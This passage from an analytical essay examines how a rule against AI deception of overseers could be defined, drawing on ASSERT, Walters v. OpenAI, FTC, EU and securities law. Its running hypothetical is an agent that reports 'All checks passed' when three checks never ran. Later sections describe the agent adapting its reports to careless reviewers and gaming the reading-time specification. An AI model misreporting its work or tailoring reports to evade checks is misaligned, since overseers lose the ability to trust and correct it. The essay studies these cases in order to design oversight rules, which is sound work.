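That calculation uses simple distance. For more complicated questions, Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole probability distributions and penalises misplaced certainty more heavily. The choice of measure can change the verdict, so a clause that adopts the definition has to name one. If the reviewer had moved only to 0.89, she would be 0.09 from 0.8, closer than the 0.10 she started at. But the divergence, with the informed credence as the reference point, would rise from about 0.026 to 0.034, putting her further away by that measure.

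It would also have to change the meaning of "available". Tarsney means information available to humanity as a whole, such as records on the public internet. A developer's internal test log doesn't qualify, so on a literal reading, the reviewer's informed credence would not reflect the document that shows the summary is false. For overseers, the clause should cover everything in the records of the developer and its AI systems.

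An evaluator applying the definition directly would have to compare people's beliefs before they saw a system's output, after they saw it, and after they had studied the question properly. Tarsney concedes that this is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Evaluating a single model would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce many variants of each model. Limiting the evaluation to one kind of report and one group of overseers would reduce the work. Thirty reviewers reading 20 reports each, at 15 minutes a report, would need 150 hours, plus the time to establish what they would believe when fully informed. That is practical for a major release but not for every update.

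### Scoring the output without a human reader

Tarsney would address the problem of scale by giving part of the assessment to other AI systems. In August 2026, Microsoft researchers published a tool of this general kind, described in *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026). One AI model plays a user and talks to the system under test. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript against a written list of criteria.

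The researchers define deception as material misrepresentation in a conversation. A system misrepresents something if it conveys, even by implication or omission, something that conflicts with the "reference basis" (the documents, tool outputs and other facts that the auditors treat as true) or claims more certainty than those facts support. The misrepresentation is material if correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to the user's understanding, reliance or decision. The researchers do not consider intent, because a transcript does not reveal it, and they do not measure whether anyone believed the system.

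One of their examples closely resembles the forty checks. A system claims to have run some code and seen the tests pass, but the transcript shows that it ran nothing. If the log is the reference basis, the agent's summary would fail in the same way, even if no one had read it. It would still fail if the agent later corrected it, because ASSERT treats a correction as repairing a misrepresentation, not undoing it.

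California's SB 53 takes a similar approach to developers. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, on its face, does not require that anybody believed them. Rules like this avoid having to prove a belief, but materiality still requires someone to judge what a correction would have changed. In ASSERT, the judge model decides this, and the results depend heavily on which model is the judge. The researchers ran 120 conversations with each of three systems and had all three models judge them. The figures are the share of conversations that the judge found free of violations.

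| System tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge, and Opus 4.7 ranks first under the other two judges. Even where the totals are close, the judges often disagree about individual cases. Between them, the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges flagged 36 of the conversations with GPT-5.5, but both flagged only 10 of those. Changing how much evidence the GPT-5.5 judge was told to require before flagging a violation moved the result from about 80% to over 90%.

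A longer list of criteria can also make a system look more deceptive when its behaviour has not changed, because a conversation fails if it breaches any criterion that applies. If ten criteria apply and the judge wrongly finds a breach of each 2% of the time, independently, it will fail about 18% of faultless conversations (1 − 0.98^10). Fogliato and colleagues present this as a simple model, not as an estimate of their judges' errors.

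ASSERT therefore uses a judge model's interpretation of the output instead of the overseer's. This is better in one respect, because anyone can rerun the judge model on the same transcript. A tribunal that relied on such a score should still ask for results from several judge models.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2025, the judge in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case, had to decide how the law treats an AI system's output that is plainly false but that its reader does not believe. The case appears to have been the first lawsuit alleging that a chatbot produced defamatory content, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

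The reader was Frederick Riehl, a journalist who edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On May 3, 2023, he used ChatGPT to look into a lawsuit the foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account, drawn largely from Riehl's testimony and the chat logs. Riehl already had the complaint and a press release about the suit. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately.

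He then started a new conversation and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet. When he persisted, it described a different lawsuit, in which the foundation's treasurer was accused of embezzlement. He asked again, and it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and a friend of Riehl's. Walters had never been the treasurer, and there was no such lawsuit. Riehl searched for news of it, found nothing, and called the head of the foundation, who told him that ChatGPT had made it up. He never published the story.

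Walters sued OpenAI for defamation that June. The judge, Tracie Cason, refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* notes that she gave no detailed reasons. In May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* sets out.

She first held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it to state "actual facts". OpenAI had warned users, in its terms of use and elsewhere, that ChatGPT could make errors. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link, and that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, before the lawsuit existed. Riehl knew from experience that it sometimes invented things. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports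 that the court also relied on the fact that Riehl did not believe the output.

Second, Walters failed to prove fault. He had not shown what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken, and Cason held that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statements were false or likely to be false, and he could not. Finally, he had admitted that he suffered no harm, and he had never asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages.

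In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) had argued against giving the warnings so much weight. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. He said that libel law would be very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough to avoid liability. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he also pointed out that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool, so users would reasonably take its answers as factual.

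According to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, Riehl testified that he at one point suspected ChatGPT might be describing another lawsuit against Walters, which it had found in files that were not public. OpenAI answered that no reasonable user could have read the output that way. Under an actual-effect test, a tribunal would have to decide whether that suspicion was strong enough to count as a belief, and whether its short duration mattered. Under a reasonable-reader test, it could disregard the suspicion. The rest of the evidence about Riehl supported the same result under both tests, so the case doesn't show which test should prevail when a reader believes a false output that a more careful person would have doubted.

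The ruling is also only one trial court's decision, and it concerns defamation. Defamation law protects the person a falsehood is about, whereas a belief-induction rule protects the person who hears it, and Klass treats these as different harms. The ruling is better evidence of how a judge may treat a reader who has been warned than of what counts as deceiving an overseer.

### Overseers who expect to be misled

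Almost every overseer is in a situation similar to Riehl's. Reviewers, evaluators and regulators know that AI systems make false statements, and their job is to check. If a reasonable reader in the reviewer's position would never believe "All checks passed" without opening the log, the summary cannot deceive her. The same reasoning would excuse almost any false report to a trained overseer, and would excuse more as training improved.

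The problem also affects an actual-effect test that requires a certain level of credence. Suppose the reviewer's credence that all 40 checks passed is 0.6 before she reads the summary, and that she does not open the log. The agent always writes "All checks passed" when it is true, and she knows how often it writes this when it is false. She should then update as follows.

| How often the agent writes "All checks passed" when it is false | Her credence after reading |
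|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 0.97 |
| 50% of the time | 0.75 |
| Always | 0.60 |

If she needs a credence above 0.95 to approve the release, only the first agent can give her a false belief that meets the standard. Under the rule, an agent could deceive her only if its known rate of lying were below about 8%. Any rule that depends on belief will have this feature to some extent, because people stop believing known liars. It is still a bad result for a safety rule, since the least reliable system would have the fewest recorded deceptions.

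One reply is that this creates the right incentives. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the *Walters* decision encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what they are told. That is plausible for a journalist with one story to check, but an overseer may have thousands of reports to review, and much of the point of a report is to save her from repeating the work. The two cases also differ in who controls the warning, because a developer can attach a disclaimer to everything its agents write and instruct its own reviewers to trust none of it. If that prevented a finding of deception, the developer could reduce its count of incidents without making any report more accurate. Eric Goldman's blog similarly argues that sufficient disclaimers would end libel lawsuits of this kind.

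A more promising reply is to distinguish general warnings from specific ones. A reviewer learns nothing about a particular report from a notice that reports may contain errors, since she would see it on accurate ones too. If a note states that three checks did not run, she knows exactly what is wrong. Fogliato and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scoring, where a hedge can prevent a misrepresentation if it is timely, specific and consistent with the rest of the system's output. *Walters* is compatible with this, because Riehl had specific signs that the output was wrong as well as the standing disclaimers. But some readings of the case go further. The law firm Benesch takes the court to have held that users could not treat the statements as fact because OpenAI had warned them about inaccuracy.

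The distinction does not settle every case. The reviewer may have caught the same agent last month failing to mention checks it had skipped. That knowledge is much more specific than a disclaimer, and a reasonable person would take it into account. A tribunal could ignore it only by imagining a reader who knows less than the actual reviewer.

Tarsney's definition helps here because it measures the change in the reviewer's credence and sets no minimum credence. The agent that lies half the time raises her credence from 0.60 to 0.75, when her informed credence would be close to 0. She does not believe the summary, but it has still shifted her credence in the wrong direction, and it counts as deceptive if it tends to do that. Her wariness makes the shift smaller but does not excuse it. The definition fails only for the agent that always writes "All checks passed". Its summaries carry no information,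 so a reviewer who knows this does not change her credence at all. The agent no longer misleads her, but she also cannot learn from its reports whether the checks ran.

The warnings may also matter less over time. Looking back at *Walters* a year later, the media-law blog Inforrm suggested that courts may find it harder to assume that users distrust AI as these systems become more accurate and more embedded in professional work. A reasonable-reader test would then start to protect overseers again, without any change in its wording. It is sensible for a standard to develop this way, but overseers would have no protection in the meantime, and a developer could not easily tell in advance which reports would count as deceptive.

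For overseers, the best of these options is a tendency test based on how a report is likely to move their beliefs. The test should consider people who do the job under ordinary time pressure, and general disclaimers should not count in the AI's favor. Proof that a particular overseer actually formed a false belief could make a finding more serious but should not be required. A false report that moves no one's beliefs needs a separate rule against inaccurate reporting, which the tribunal could apply by comparing the report with the log, without considering the effect on the reader.

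## Borrowing the reasonable reader from advertising and securities law

Anyone who applies a tendency test has to describe the people whose beliefs a report is likely to change: how much they understand, how much time they have, and what they already know about the system. Advertising and securities regulators have used such hypothetical readers for decades, and someone drafting a rule on AI deception can borrow much of what those regulators have settled.

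### The FTC's three elements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US statute against "deceptive acts or practices". In October 1983, it wrote to a congressional committee to explain how it interprets those words. In this *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) said that it would find deception if:

1. there is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
2. it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
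3. it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

Two commissioners dissented, but the agency kept the test, and the FTC (2016) repeated it in a later policy statement.

The first element depends on what the advertisement conveyed. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement, including which phrases appear next to each other. A Listerine label mentioned colds and sore throats directly after claiming that the mouthwash killed germs, and the Commission found that the combination implied it could prevent or cure them. When the advertisement alone is not enough to show what was implied, the FTC wants outside evidence, such as expert opinion or consumer surveys. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods on sale in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed native Alaskans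 had made them by hand.

The agent's "All checks passed" is an express but ambiguous claim. The FTC has the kind of interpretive rule for such claims that Klass found missing from the law of deceit. If reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false meaning. A tribunal using this rule could treat the agent's claim as false if reasonable reviewers could take "all" to mean the 40 checks on the list, even if it could also mean the 37 that ran.

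The FTC presumes that some claims are material, including express claims and those that significantly involve health or safety. The agent's summary fits both categories. A company can rebut the presumption, and the developer might do so by showing that its reviewers routinely approve models with three checks missing.

The FTC also treats materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept", because a consumer who would have chosen differently has lost something. The two can differ for overseers. If the reviewer had known about the three skipped checks, she might have delayed the release, run them, and found that they passed. In that case her mistake would be material, because the truth would have changed her decision, but it would have injured nobody. A rule for overseers should require materiality but not injury.

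### Which readers, and how many

A seller isn't liable for every misunderstanding. The FTC gives the example of a few people believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would take it. It would judge a cure marketed to the terminally ill by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill person, who may be especially ready to believe in it, and a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know.

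Under this approach, a tribunal would judge the agent's summary by its effect on trained reviewers, and the reviewer's note by its effect on the regulator's staff. Training does not always make a reader harder to mislead. A layperson might take "passed" to mean nothing went wrong, while a test engineer might take it to mean that each check ran to completion and met a stated threshold. If the checks did not, the engineer would have a more detailed false belief than the layperson.

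The FTC explains in an endnote that a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". It gives no percentage, and adds that an interpretation can be reasonable even if particularly sophisticated consumers do not share it.

This affects the earlier example of 100 reviewers, in which the summary misled 60 but passed the reasonable-reader test. The FTC allows for several kinds of reasonable reader, so the 60 are not unreasonable just because the other 40 opened the log. If a deadline made it reasonable for even 20 of the 60 to stop at the summary, those 20 could be a significant minority. But in that example the company told reviewers to open logs and gave them time to do it, so it is hard to call any of the 60 reasonable.

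The FTC accepts that reasonable consumers may only glance at a headline, so accurate text underneath may not correct it. In a case against Litton Industries, a headline misdescribed who had taken part in a survey. The Commission held that the fine print was inadequate, although it disclosed that the survey covered only service agencies that Litton had authorised. In a case about a contest, the text did correct a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text. A developer could similarly have the approval form ask the reviewer to copy the number of completed checks from the log, so that she would usually discover the truth before she signed.

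### The EU's average consumer

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive uses a similar figure, the "average consumer", who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the practice is unfair if it is likely to distort the behaviour of the group's average member. National courts use their judgment to decide how the typical consumer would react. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* (Emiliou, 2024), written to advise the EU's Court of Justice, points to the directive's statement that the test is not statistical.

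Emiliou was advising on a case about an Italian bank, Compass Banca. From 2015 to 2018, the bank offered its personal loan customers insurance unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but customers signed both contracts together. Italy's competition authority thought this framing led people to believe they had to take both, and wanted seven days between the signatures. When the bank refused, the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. An Italian court then asked whether the average consumer should be someone with ordinary cognitive biases instead of a perfectly rational buyer.

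The Court of Justice answered in a judgment of November 14, 2024 (EUR-Lex, 2024). According to the blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), this was the first time the Court had elaborated on who the average consumer is. It held that the standard is objective and does not depend on what a particular customer knew. But "well-informed" covers only what a court can reasonably presume all consumers know, not the details of the transaction, because the trader has to supply those.

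This supports separating general warnings from specific ones. A reasonable reviewer knows that AI systems make mistakes, but it was the agent's job to tell her that three checks had not run.

The Court held that a court may take biases into account, but that the risk of a bias is not enough. Someone must establish that, in the particular circumstances, the practice could affect a reasonably well-informed and circumspect person enough to materially alter their behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, think this threshold is rather high and expect national courts to apply it differently.

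Suppose a reviewer has read 50 accurate summaries in a row and stops looking closely at the 51st. A tribunal following *Compass Banca* might accept evidence from a trial in which the developer's trained reviewers, working with normal care, missed far more false summaries after a run of accurate ones, but it would not accept a general claim that people trust machines too much. Requiring such strong evidence makes sense when a regulator may fine a bank millions of euros. A drafter could ask for less if a finding only requires the developer to retest its agent.

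The Court's approach to remedies may also be worth borrowing. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025) summarises the ruling as allowing an authority to require a reasonable cooling-off period once it has found a practice unfair, unless something less burdensome would work equally well. The equivalent for a reviewer would be a fixed wait between receiving a summary and approving a release. This would help only if she had time to open the log during the wait.

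### The investor's "total mix"

Securities law has its own hypothetical reader, the reasonable investor. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what companies had to tell shareholders before a vote, the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, which counted a fact as material if a shareholder *might* consider it important, because it worried that companies afraid of liability would bury shareholders in trivial detail.

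That worry is stronger with AI agents, because an agent can easily write a 300-page report. If a rule punished every omission that might interest an overseer, developers would train their agents to include everything, and the three skipped checks would be harder to find.

Under the total mix standard, the same false sentence can also matter more to some readers than to others. The regulator had only the reviewer's note, so learning that three checks had not run would have greatly changed the mix. The reviewer had a log listing the skipped checks, and if that log counts as available to her, the correction would have added little. But if she had no time to read it, the information was available only in theory, and the correction would have mattered to her almost as much as to the regulator. A clause that borrows the phrase "total mix" therefore has to specify when information counts as available.

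### Opinions

Agents also report opinions. Suppose the summary had ended, "In my assessment, the model is ready for release." In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered statements of opinion in the documents that companies file when they offer securities to the public. As Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains, an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it later turns out to be wrong. But the company can be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out material facts about its inquiry or knowledge and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement.

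Sincerity matters little under a rule that ignores intent, but the part about omitted facts transfers well. A reviewer who reads "ready for release" will assume that the agent ran the required checks before forming this view. If the agent skipped three of them, the opinion is misleading regardless of what the agent "thought", even if the model is ready.

The rule has a limit that a drafter should keep. The US Supreme Court (2015) held that an opinion is not misleading merely because its author knows of an undisclosed fact that points the other way, since reasonable investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion. Reviewers should not expect this either, so if all 40 checks had run and one had passed by a narrow margin, the agent could call the model ready without mentioning the margin.

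The FTC is stricter about experts and generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because consumers can usually rely on it. An agent that tests models is in the position of an expert, and a human reviewer may be unable to repeat its work. But the FTC's approach would treat every honest misjudgment about readiness as a false statement, so the *Omnicare* rule is better for these assessments.

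### Half-truths and silence

If the agent had written "Thirty-seven checks passed" and omitted the other three, its statement would have been accurate but incomplete. Klass gives the classic legal example of a half-truth, in which someone selling land tells the buyer about two roads planned nearby but not about a third that will run through the property. By volunteering the first two, the seller implies there are no others.

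The US Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) is the main recent authority on the difference between a half-truth and silence. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil that was about 3% sulfur. In 2016, a United Nations body adopted a rule limiting the sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued for fraud, arguing that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends of this kind.

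The Court unanimously held that breaking the disclosure regulation was not enough to violate Rule 10b-5(b), the fraud rule that Moab relied on, because that rule covers false statements and half-truths but not pure omissions. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*, the Court defined a pure omission as saying nothing "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence".

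One of Moab's arguments matters more for overseers than it did for investors. Moab said investors know that companies must disclose important trends, so they take silence to mean there are none. The Court replied that accepting this argument would turn a rule about fraud into a rule about disclosure. It noted that another provision of securities law does impose liability for leaving out required facts.

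A reviewer could reason as Moab did. Suppose the company's procedure requires agents to report every skipped check, and the agent files no report. The reviewer will infer that none were skipped, because the procedure gives her reason to. On the Court's definition, this silence may not be a pure omission, because the circumstances give it a meaning. A careful drafter would not rely on that argument and would state in the rule that, if a procedure requires the agent to report something, failing to report it counts as a statement that there was nothing to report. The FTC already treats omissions in a similar way, asking whether silence leaves consumers with a false but reasonable expectation.

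### Specific and boilerplate warnings

Under a 1995 US statute, a company can defend a private lawsuit over a forecast by showing that it gave "meaningful cautionary statements" about what might make the forecast wrong. Boilerplate, meaning standard language that could appear in any company's documents, does not qualify. The defense does not cover statements about past or present facts.

This would rule out most disclaimers that a developer might attach to an agent's report. "All checks passed" describes the past, so a warning about uncertainty does not apply to it. "The model will pass the outside evaluator's tests" is a forecast, and a warning could make it less misleading, but only if it gave the reason for doubt. For example, the agent could write that three of the evaluator's tests resemble checks it had not run. A general notice that AI agents can make mistakes would not help, although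 such warnings counted in OpenAI's favour in *Walters*.

The FTC took a similar position on advertisements. Listerine's ads included pro forma statements that it did not provide "absolute prevention," followed by promises of fewer colds. The FTC found that, because of those promises, the statements failed to correct the message that Listerine prevented colds.

Even a specific warning can mislead if its tense is wrong. An agent that has skipped three checks could write, "Some checks may not run if the test server is busy." The sentence is true and identifies a real cause, but a tribunal should treat it as a half-truth because a reviewer would probably take it as a warning about the future, when the checks have already been skipped.

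### Enforcement without reliance

A private investor who sues for securities fraud must normally prove reliance, meaning that they acted on the false statement or on the belief it produced, though courts sometimes presume this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, does not have to prove reliance when it enforces the same rule.

An investor who sues has to prove reliance because they are seeking compensation, and a statement that had no effect on their decision did not cause their loss. The SEC is enforcing a prohibition, so it does not have to prove reliance. Rule 10b-5(b) makes it unlawful to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with a securities trade, and a company can do that even if no investor believes the statement. The FTC does not have to prove reliance either.

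A rule about AI deception could require different proof for different consequences. An outside evaluator that wants the developer to pay for work wasted because of a false report should have to show that it relied on the report. A regulator that wants the developer to record an incident or retrain the agent should only have to show that the report was likely to mislead.

The SEC does not have to prove reliance, but to establish fraud under Rule 10b-5 it must prove an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. A belief-induction rule has no such requirement, so if a drafter also removes reliance, little remains to separate deception from ordinary error. The FTC is the better model because intent is not among its three elements. It limits its rule through reasonableness and materiality, so a clause on AI deception would have to define both carefully.

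### Specifying a reasonable overseer

"A reasonable overseer" is too vague to provide those bounds. Two tribunals could imagine different people and reach different verdicts on the same report. A clause should instead list the features that affect what an overseer will believe:

- **Expertise.** What she can understand without help, such as whether she can interpret a test log.
- **Time.** How long she has for each report, including any forms she must complete.
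- **Access.** Which records she can open and what tools she has for searching them.
- **Prior warnings.** What she has learned about this system's particular faults.

Two versions of the developer's review team could differ only in how many reports each reviewer handles a day, with 12 on one team and 60 on the other. Both teams consist of engineers who can read logs and who work eight-hour days. Both have the log for the forty checks, which takes 20 minutes to read at 30 seconds an entry, and neither has had any specific warning about the agent.

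| | 12 reports a day | 60 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per report | 40 minutes | 8 minutes |
| What a reasonable reviewer reads | Summary and full log | Summary only |
| What she believes | 37 checks passed and 3 did not run | All 40 checks passed |
| Verdict on the summary | Not deceptive | Deceptive |

The agent wrote the same sentence in both cases, so the verdict depends entirely on the reviewers' workload. The summary is more dangerous where reviewers have eight minutes, and a tendency test is meant to measure that danger, though some people will find the result unfair to the agent's developer.

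One might expect the busy reviewer to check some of the log as well. If the summary and the form take two minutes, she has six left, enough to check 12 of the log's 40 entries. If she picks them at random, the chance that she misses all three skipped checks is (28 × 27 × 26) / (40 × 39 × 38), or about 33%. Whether the summary is deceptive then depends on how many reasonable readers a report must mislead. A third of them would probably be a significant minority, so the summary is still deceptive by the FTC's standard, but not under a rule requiring that a reasonable reader would more likely than not be misled.

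Search tools would matter even more. If the busy reviewer can search the log for "skipped", she needs a few seconds instead of 20 minutes. Whether she would think to search depends on prior warnings. If she knows that this agent left skipped checks out of a report last month, she has an obvious reason to search, so the verdict changes back to "not deceptive".

A tribunal should take these values from how people actually work. If the company manual allows 40 minutes for a report but the rota gives each reviewer 60 reports in an eight-hour day, the right figure is eight minutes. Otherwise, a developer could protect its agents by writing a manual that reviewers have no time to follow. If the developer bought the agent from another company, however, it seems fairer to judge the agent by the conditions the developer told the supplier to expect, because the supplier does not control the rota.

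An automated monitor leaves less to imagine, because the specification can include the program's exact version, its instructions and the files it receives.

### One expert with a duty to check

The advertising and securities rules concern large groups of people who have no duty to check what they are told, whereas an overseer may be a single expert who is paid to check. This difference affects several of the borrowed parts.

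The "significant minority" test requires a large enough group of readers. A large developer with 100 reviewers has one, but perhaps only three people in the world can properly assess whether a model is able to copy itself. The EU's average consumer test works better here because it is not statistical. A tribunal could describe the reasonable expert in writing and ask one or two independent experts to read the report under the same conditions. Their reactions would be evidence of what a reasonable expert would believe, though weak evidence if they disagreed.

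A more serious difference is that overseers are employed to check what they are told, whereas consumers can be reasonable even if they read only the headline. But if an overseer could never reasonably believe a statement that she could have checked, an accurate log would excuse any false summary, however long the log was. Her duty should affect how much she is expected to check with the time and access she actually has.

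The FTC is also cautious about bringing cases over products that are cheap, easy to evaluate and frequently bought, because their sellers depend on repeat purchases and have little to gain from misleading people. The same reasoning probably does not apply to an agent's reports, even if reviewers read them every day. A shopper finds out that coffee is bad by drinking it, but a reviewer who approves a report with three missing checks may never find out. If the agent's training rewards approvals, each undetected omission could make the next one more likely.

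The materiality test can be applied to AI oversight with one change. The FTC does not ask whether consumers have a good reason for preferring one product to another. But an overseer decides on behalf of others and usually has a policy to follow, so a fact should be material if it matters to the decision she is supposed to make, even if she would have ignored it.

### Systems that adapt to their reader

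An advertisement or a company filing is usually the same for everyone who sees it, but an AI agent can write a different report for each overseer. It may also have a record of how each one responded to earlier reports. If it learns that one reviewer never opens logs, it can leave bad news out of her report and put it only in the log.

A fixed reasonable-reader standard works badly here. Under the specification that allows 40 minutes per report, the reasonable reviewer opens the log, so the agent's reports never count as deceptive, even though they mislead this reviewer every time. The objective standard in *Compass Banca* has the same weakness, because it does not protect a consumer who is less circumspect than average. Hinrichs and De Hert report similar criticism from scholars of online markets, where companies can identify an individual's biases and exploit them. Consumer law has not solved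 this problem, so a drafter cannot borrow a solution from it.

Under its rule about groups, the FTC judges a claim aimed at the terminally ill by its effect on them. By the same reasoning, a report adapted to one reviewer should be judged by its effect on her. American tort law already takes a similar approach to materiality. In a passage that the FTC cites, the American Law Institute treats a fact as material if the speaker knows that this recipient, because of her own peculiarities, is likely to consider it important.

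That version depends on what the speaker knows, but a tribunal could look for adaptation in the reports. Suppose the agent sent 20 reports on work with skipped checks to a reviewer who always opens logs, and 20 to one who never does. Its summaries mentioned the skips 18 times for the first reviewer and 4 times for the second. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the difference suggests that the agent had adapted its reports to their readers, intentionally or not. The tribunal should then use the second reviewer's actual habits instead of the standard specification.

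This makes the rule protect careless reviewers more when the system exploits their carelessness. That seems right, because better training would give a reviewer some protection against a report that is merely incomplete, but an agent that adapts could find whatever she still fails to check. The agent could also adapt to the specification. If the rule assumes eight minutes of reading, an agent whose training penalises findings of deception might learn to mention the skipped checks where a reader would reach them in the seventh minute. Testing each report under a range of reading times, instead of one published figure, would make that harder.

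## Proving that the overseer formed the belief

Under a tendency test, a tribunal does not have to establish what a particular reviewer believed. Her belief still matters under an actual-effect test, in claims for compensation, and when the tribunal decides how serious a finding is. The tribunal cannot observe her belief directly, so it has to infer it from evidence, most of which could have another explanation.

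### The reviewer's own account

The simplest approach is to ask the reviewer. She knows more than anyone about what she believed, but she may be tempted to blame the summary. Even if she tries to answer honestly, she may find it hard to remember how confident she was before she learned that three checks never ran. If a finding of deception would oblige her employer, the developer, to report an incident, its managers might prefer her to say that she knew about the skipped checks and thought they didn't matter.

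The wording of the questions matters too. Asking "Did the summary make you think all 40 checks had run?" encourages the overseer to say yes. It is better to ask what she thought the agent had done, and then what she took "all" to mean.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Hayward v Zurich Insurance Company plc* (2016), Lord Toulson describes *Smith v Chadwick* (1884), in which an investor sued over a prospectus that described the output of an iron works. The House of Lords found the crucial words ambiguous, and the investor lost because he had not shown that he read them in the false sense. His own lawyer never asked him how he had understood them, and Lord Blackburn suspected that the lawyer was afraid of the answer.

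A reviewer who testifies only that she "relied on the summary" also hasn't established what she believed. If she took "all" to mean the checks that ran, her belief was true.

### Records and conduct

The reviewer's note approving the release, such as "40/40, fine to ship", is better evidence of what she believed than her testimony months later, because she wrote it before she had anything to explain. Similarly, the FAA's training group published a report that left out MCAS 15 months before the first 737 MAX crash. The omission fits a belief that the software operated only outside normal flight, which the group could not have invented in response to the crash.

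But people also create records to satisfy a procedure. If the approval form has a printed line confirming that all required checks have passed, the reviewer's signature may show only that she wanted to submit the form. Software logs can miss what she learned elsewhere. They might show that she opened the summary at 10:02, never opened the test log, and approved the release at 10:06, but the second engineer could have told her about the skipped checks.

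A reviewer's conduct is evidence of a false belief only if she would have acted differently without it. Suppose three of 40 checks were skipped, and 95% of reviewers who believe all 40 passed would approve the release. If 60% of reviewers who know about the skips would also approve, because they consider three missing checks tolerable, her approval is weak evidence that she was deceived. A tribunal that started at even odds that she held the false belief should move only to about 61% on learning that she approved.

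Suppose the team had also reserved a server that evening to finish any checks that had not run, and she cancelled the reservation. If 40% of people who held the belief would cancel, and only 2% of those who did not, the cancellation alone would raise the tribunal's estimate of the probability that she held it from 50% to about 95%.

The tribunal could base such percentages partly on her past decisions. If she had held back nine of the last ten releases whose reports named skipped checks, the tribunal might estimate that she approves only 10% of releases when she knows checks were skipped. Her approval this time would then raise the probability that she held the false belief to about 90%.

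### Zurich and the claim it doubted

People sometimes act on a statement without believing it, even when doing so is costly. Colin Hayward injured his back at work in 1998 and claimed about £419,000 in compensation. Zurich, his employer's insurer, had surveillance video of him from 1999 and stated in its defence that he had exaggerated his condition for financial gain. But it could not prove how much he had exaggerated, and its own medical expert would not state clearly in a report that he had. In October 2003, Zurich settled for just under £135,000.

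Two years later, Hayward's neighbours came forward to say that he had fully recovered at least a year before the settlement. Zurich sued to recover its money. The trial judge found that Hayward had been dishonest and later valued his real claim at £14,720. The judge also found that neither Zurich's solicitor nor its claims manager had believed Hayward when they settled, but that they had been afraid a court would believe him.

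The Court of Appeal thought this defeated Zurich's case. One of its judges, Lord Justice Briggs, held that a person can undo a contract because of a false statement only if they gave the statement some credit. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Clarke held that someone suing for deceit must show that the false statement induced them to act, and that belief is not a separate requirement. Disbelief is still relevant, because people who think a statement is false usually have another reason for what they do. But Hayward's lies led Zurich to pay more, because they increased what a judge might award him.

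A reviewer could be in a similar position. Suppose company procedure lets her block a release only if she can identify a specific failure. She doubts the summary, cannot access the log before the deadline, and expects the release committee to accept "All checks passed". She approves the release, though she thinks the summary is only 40% likely to be true. By the reasoning in *Hayward*, the summary induced her approval, but it did not deceive her under a rule that requires a false belief.

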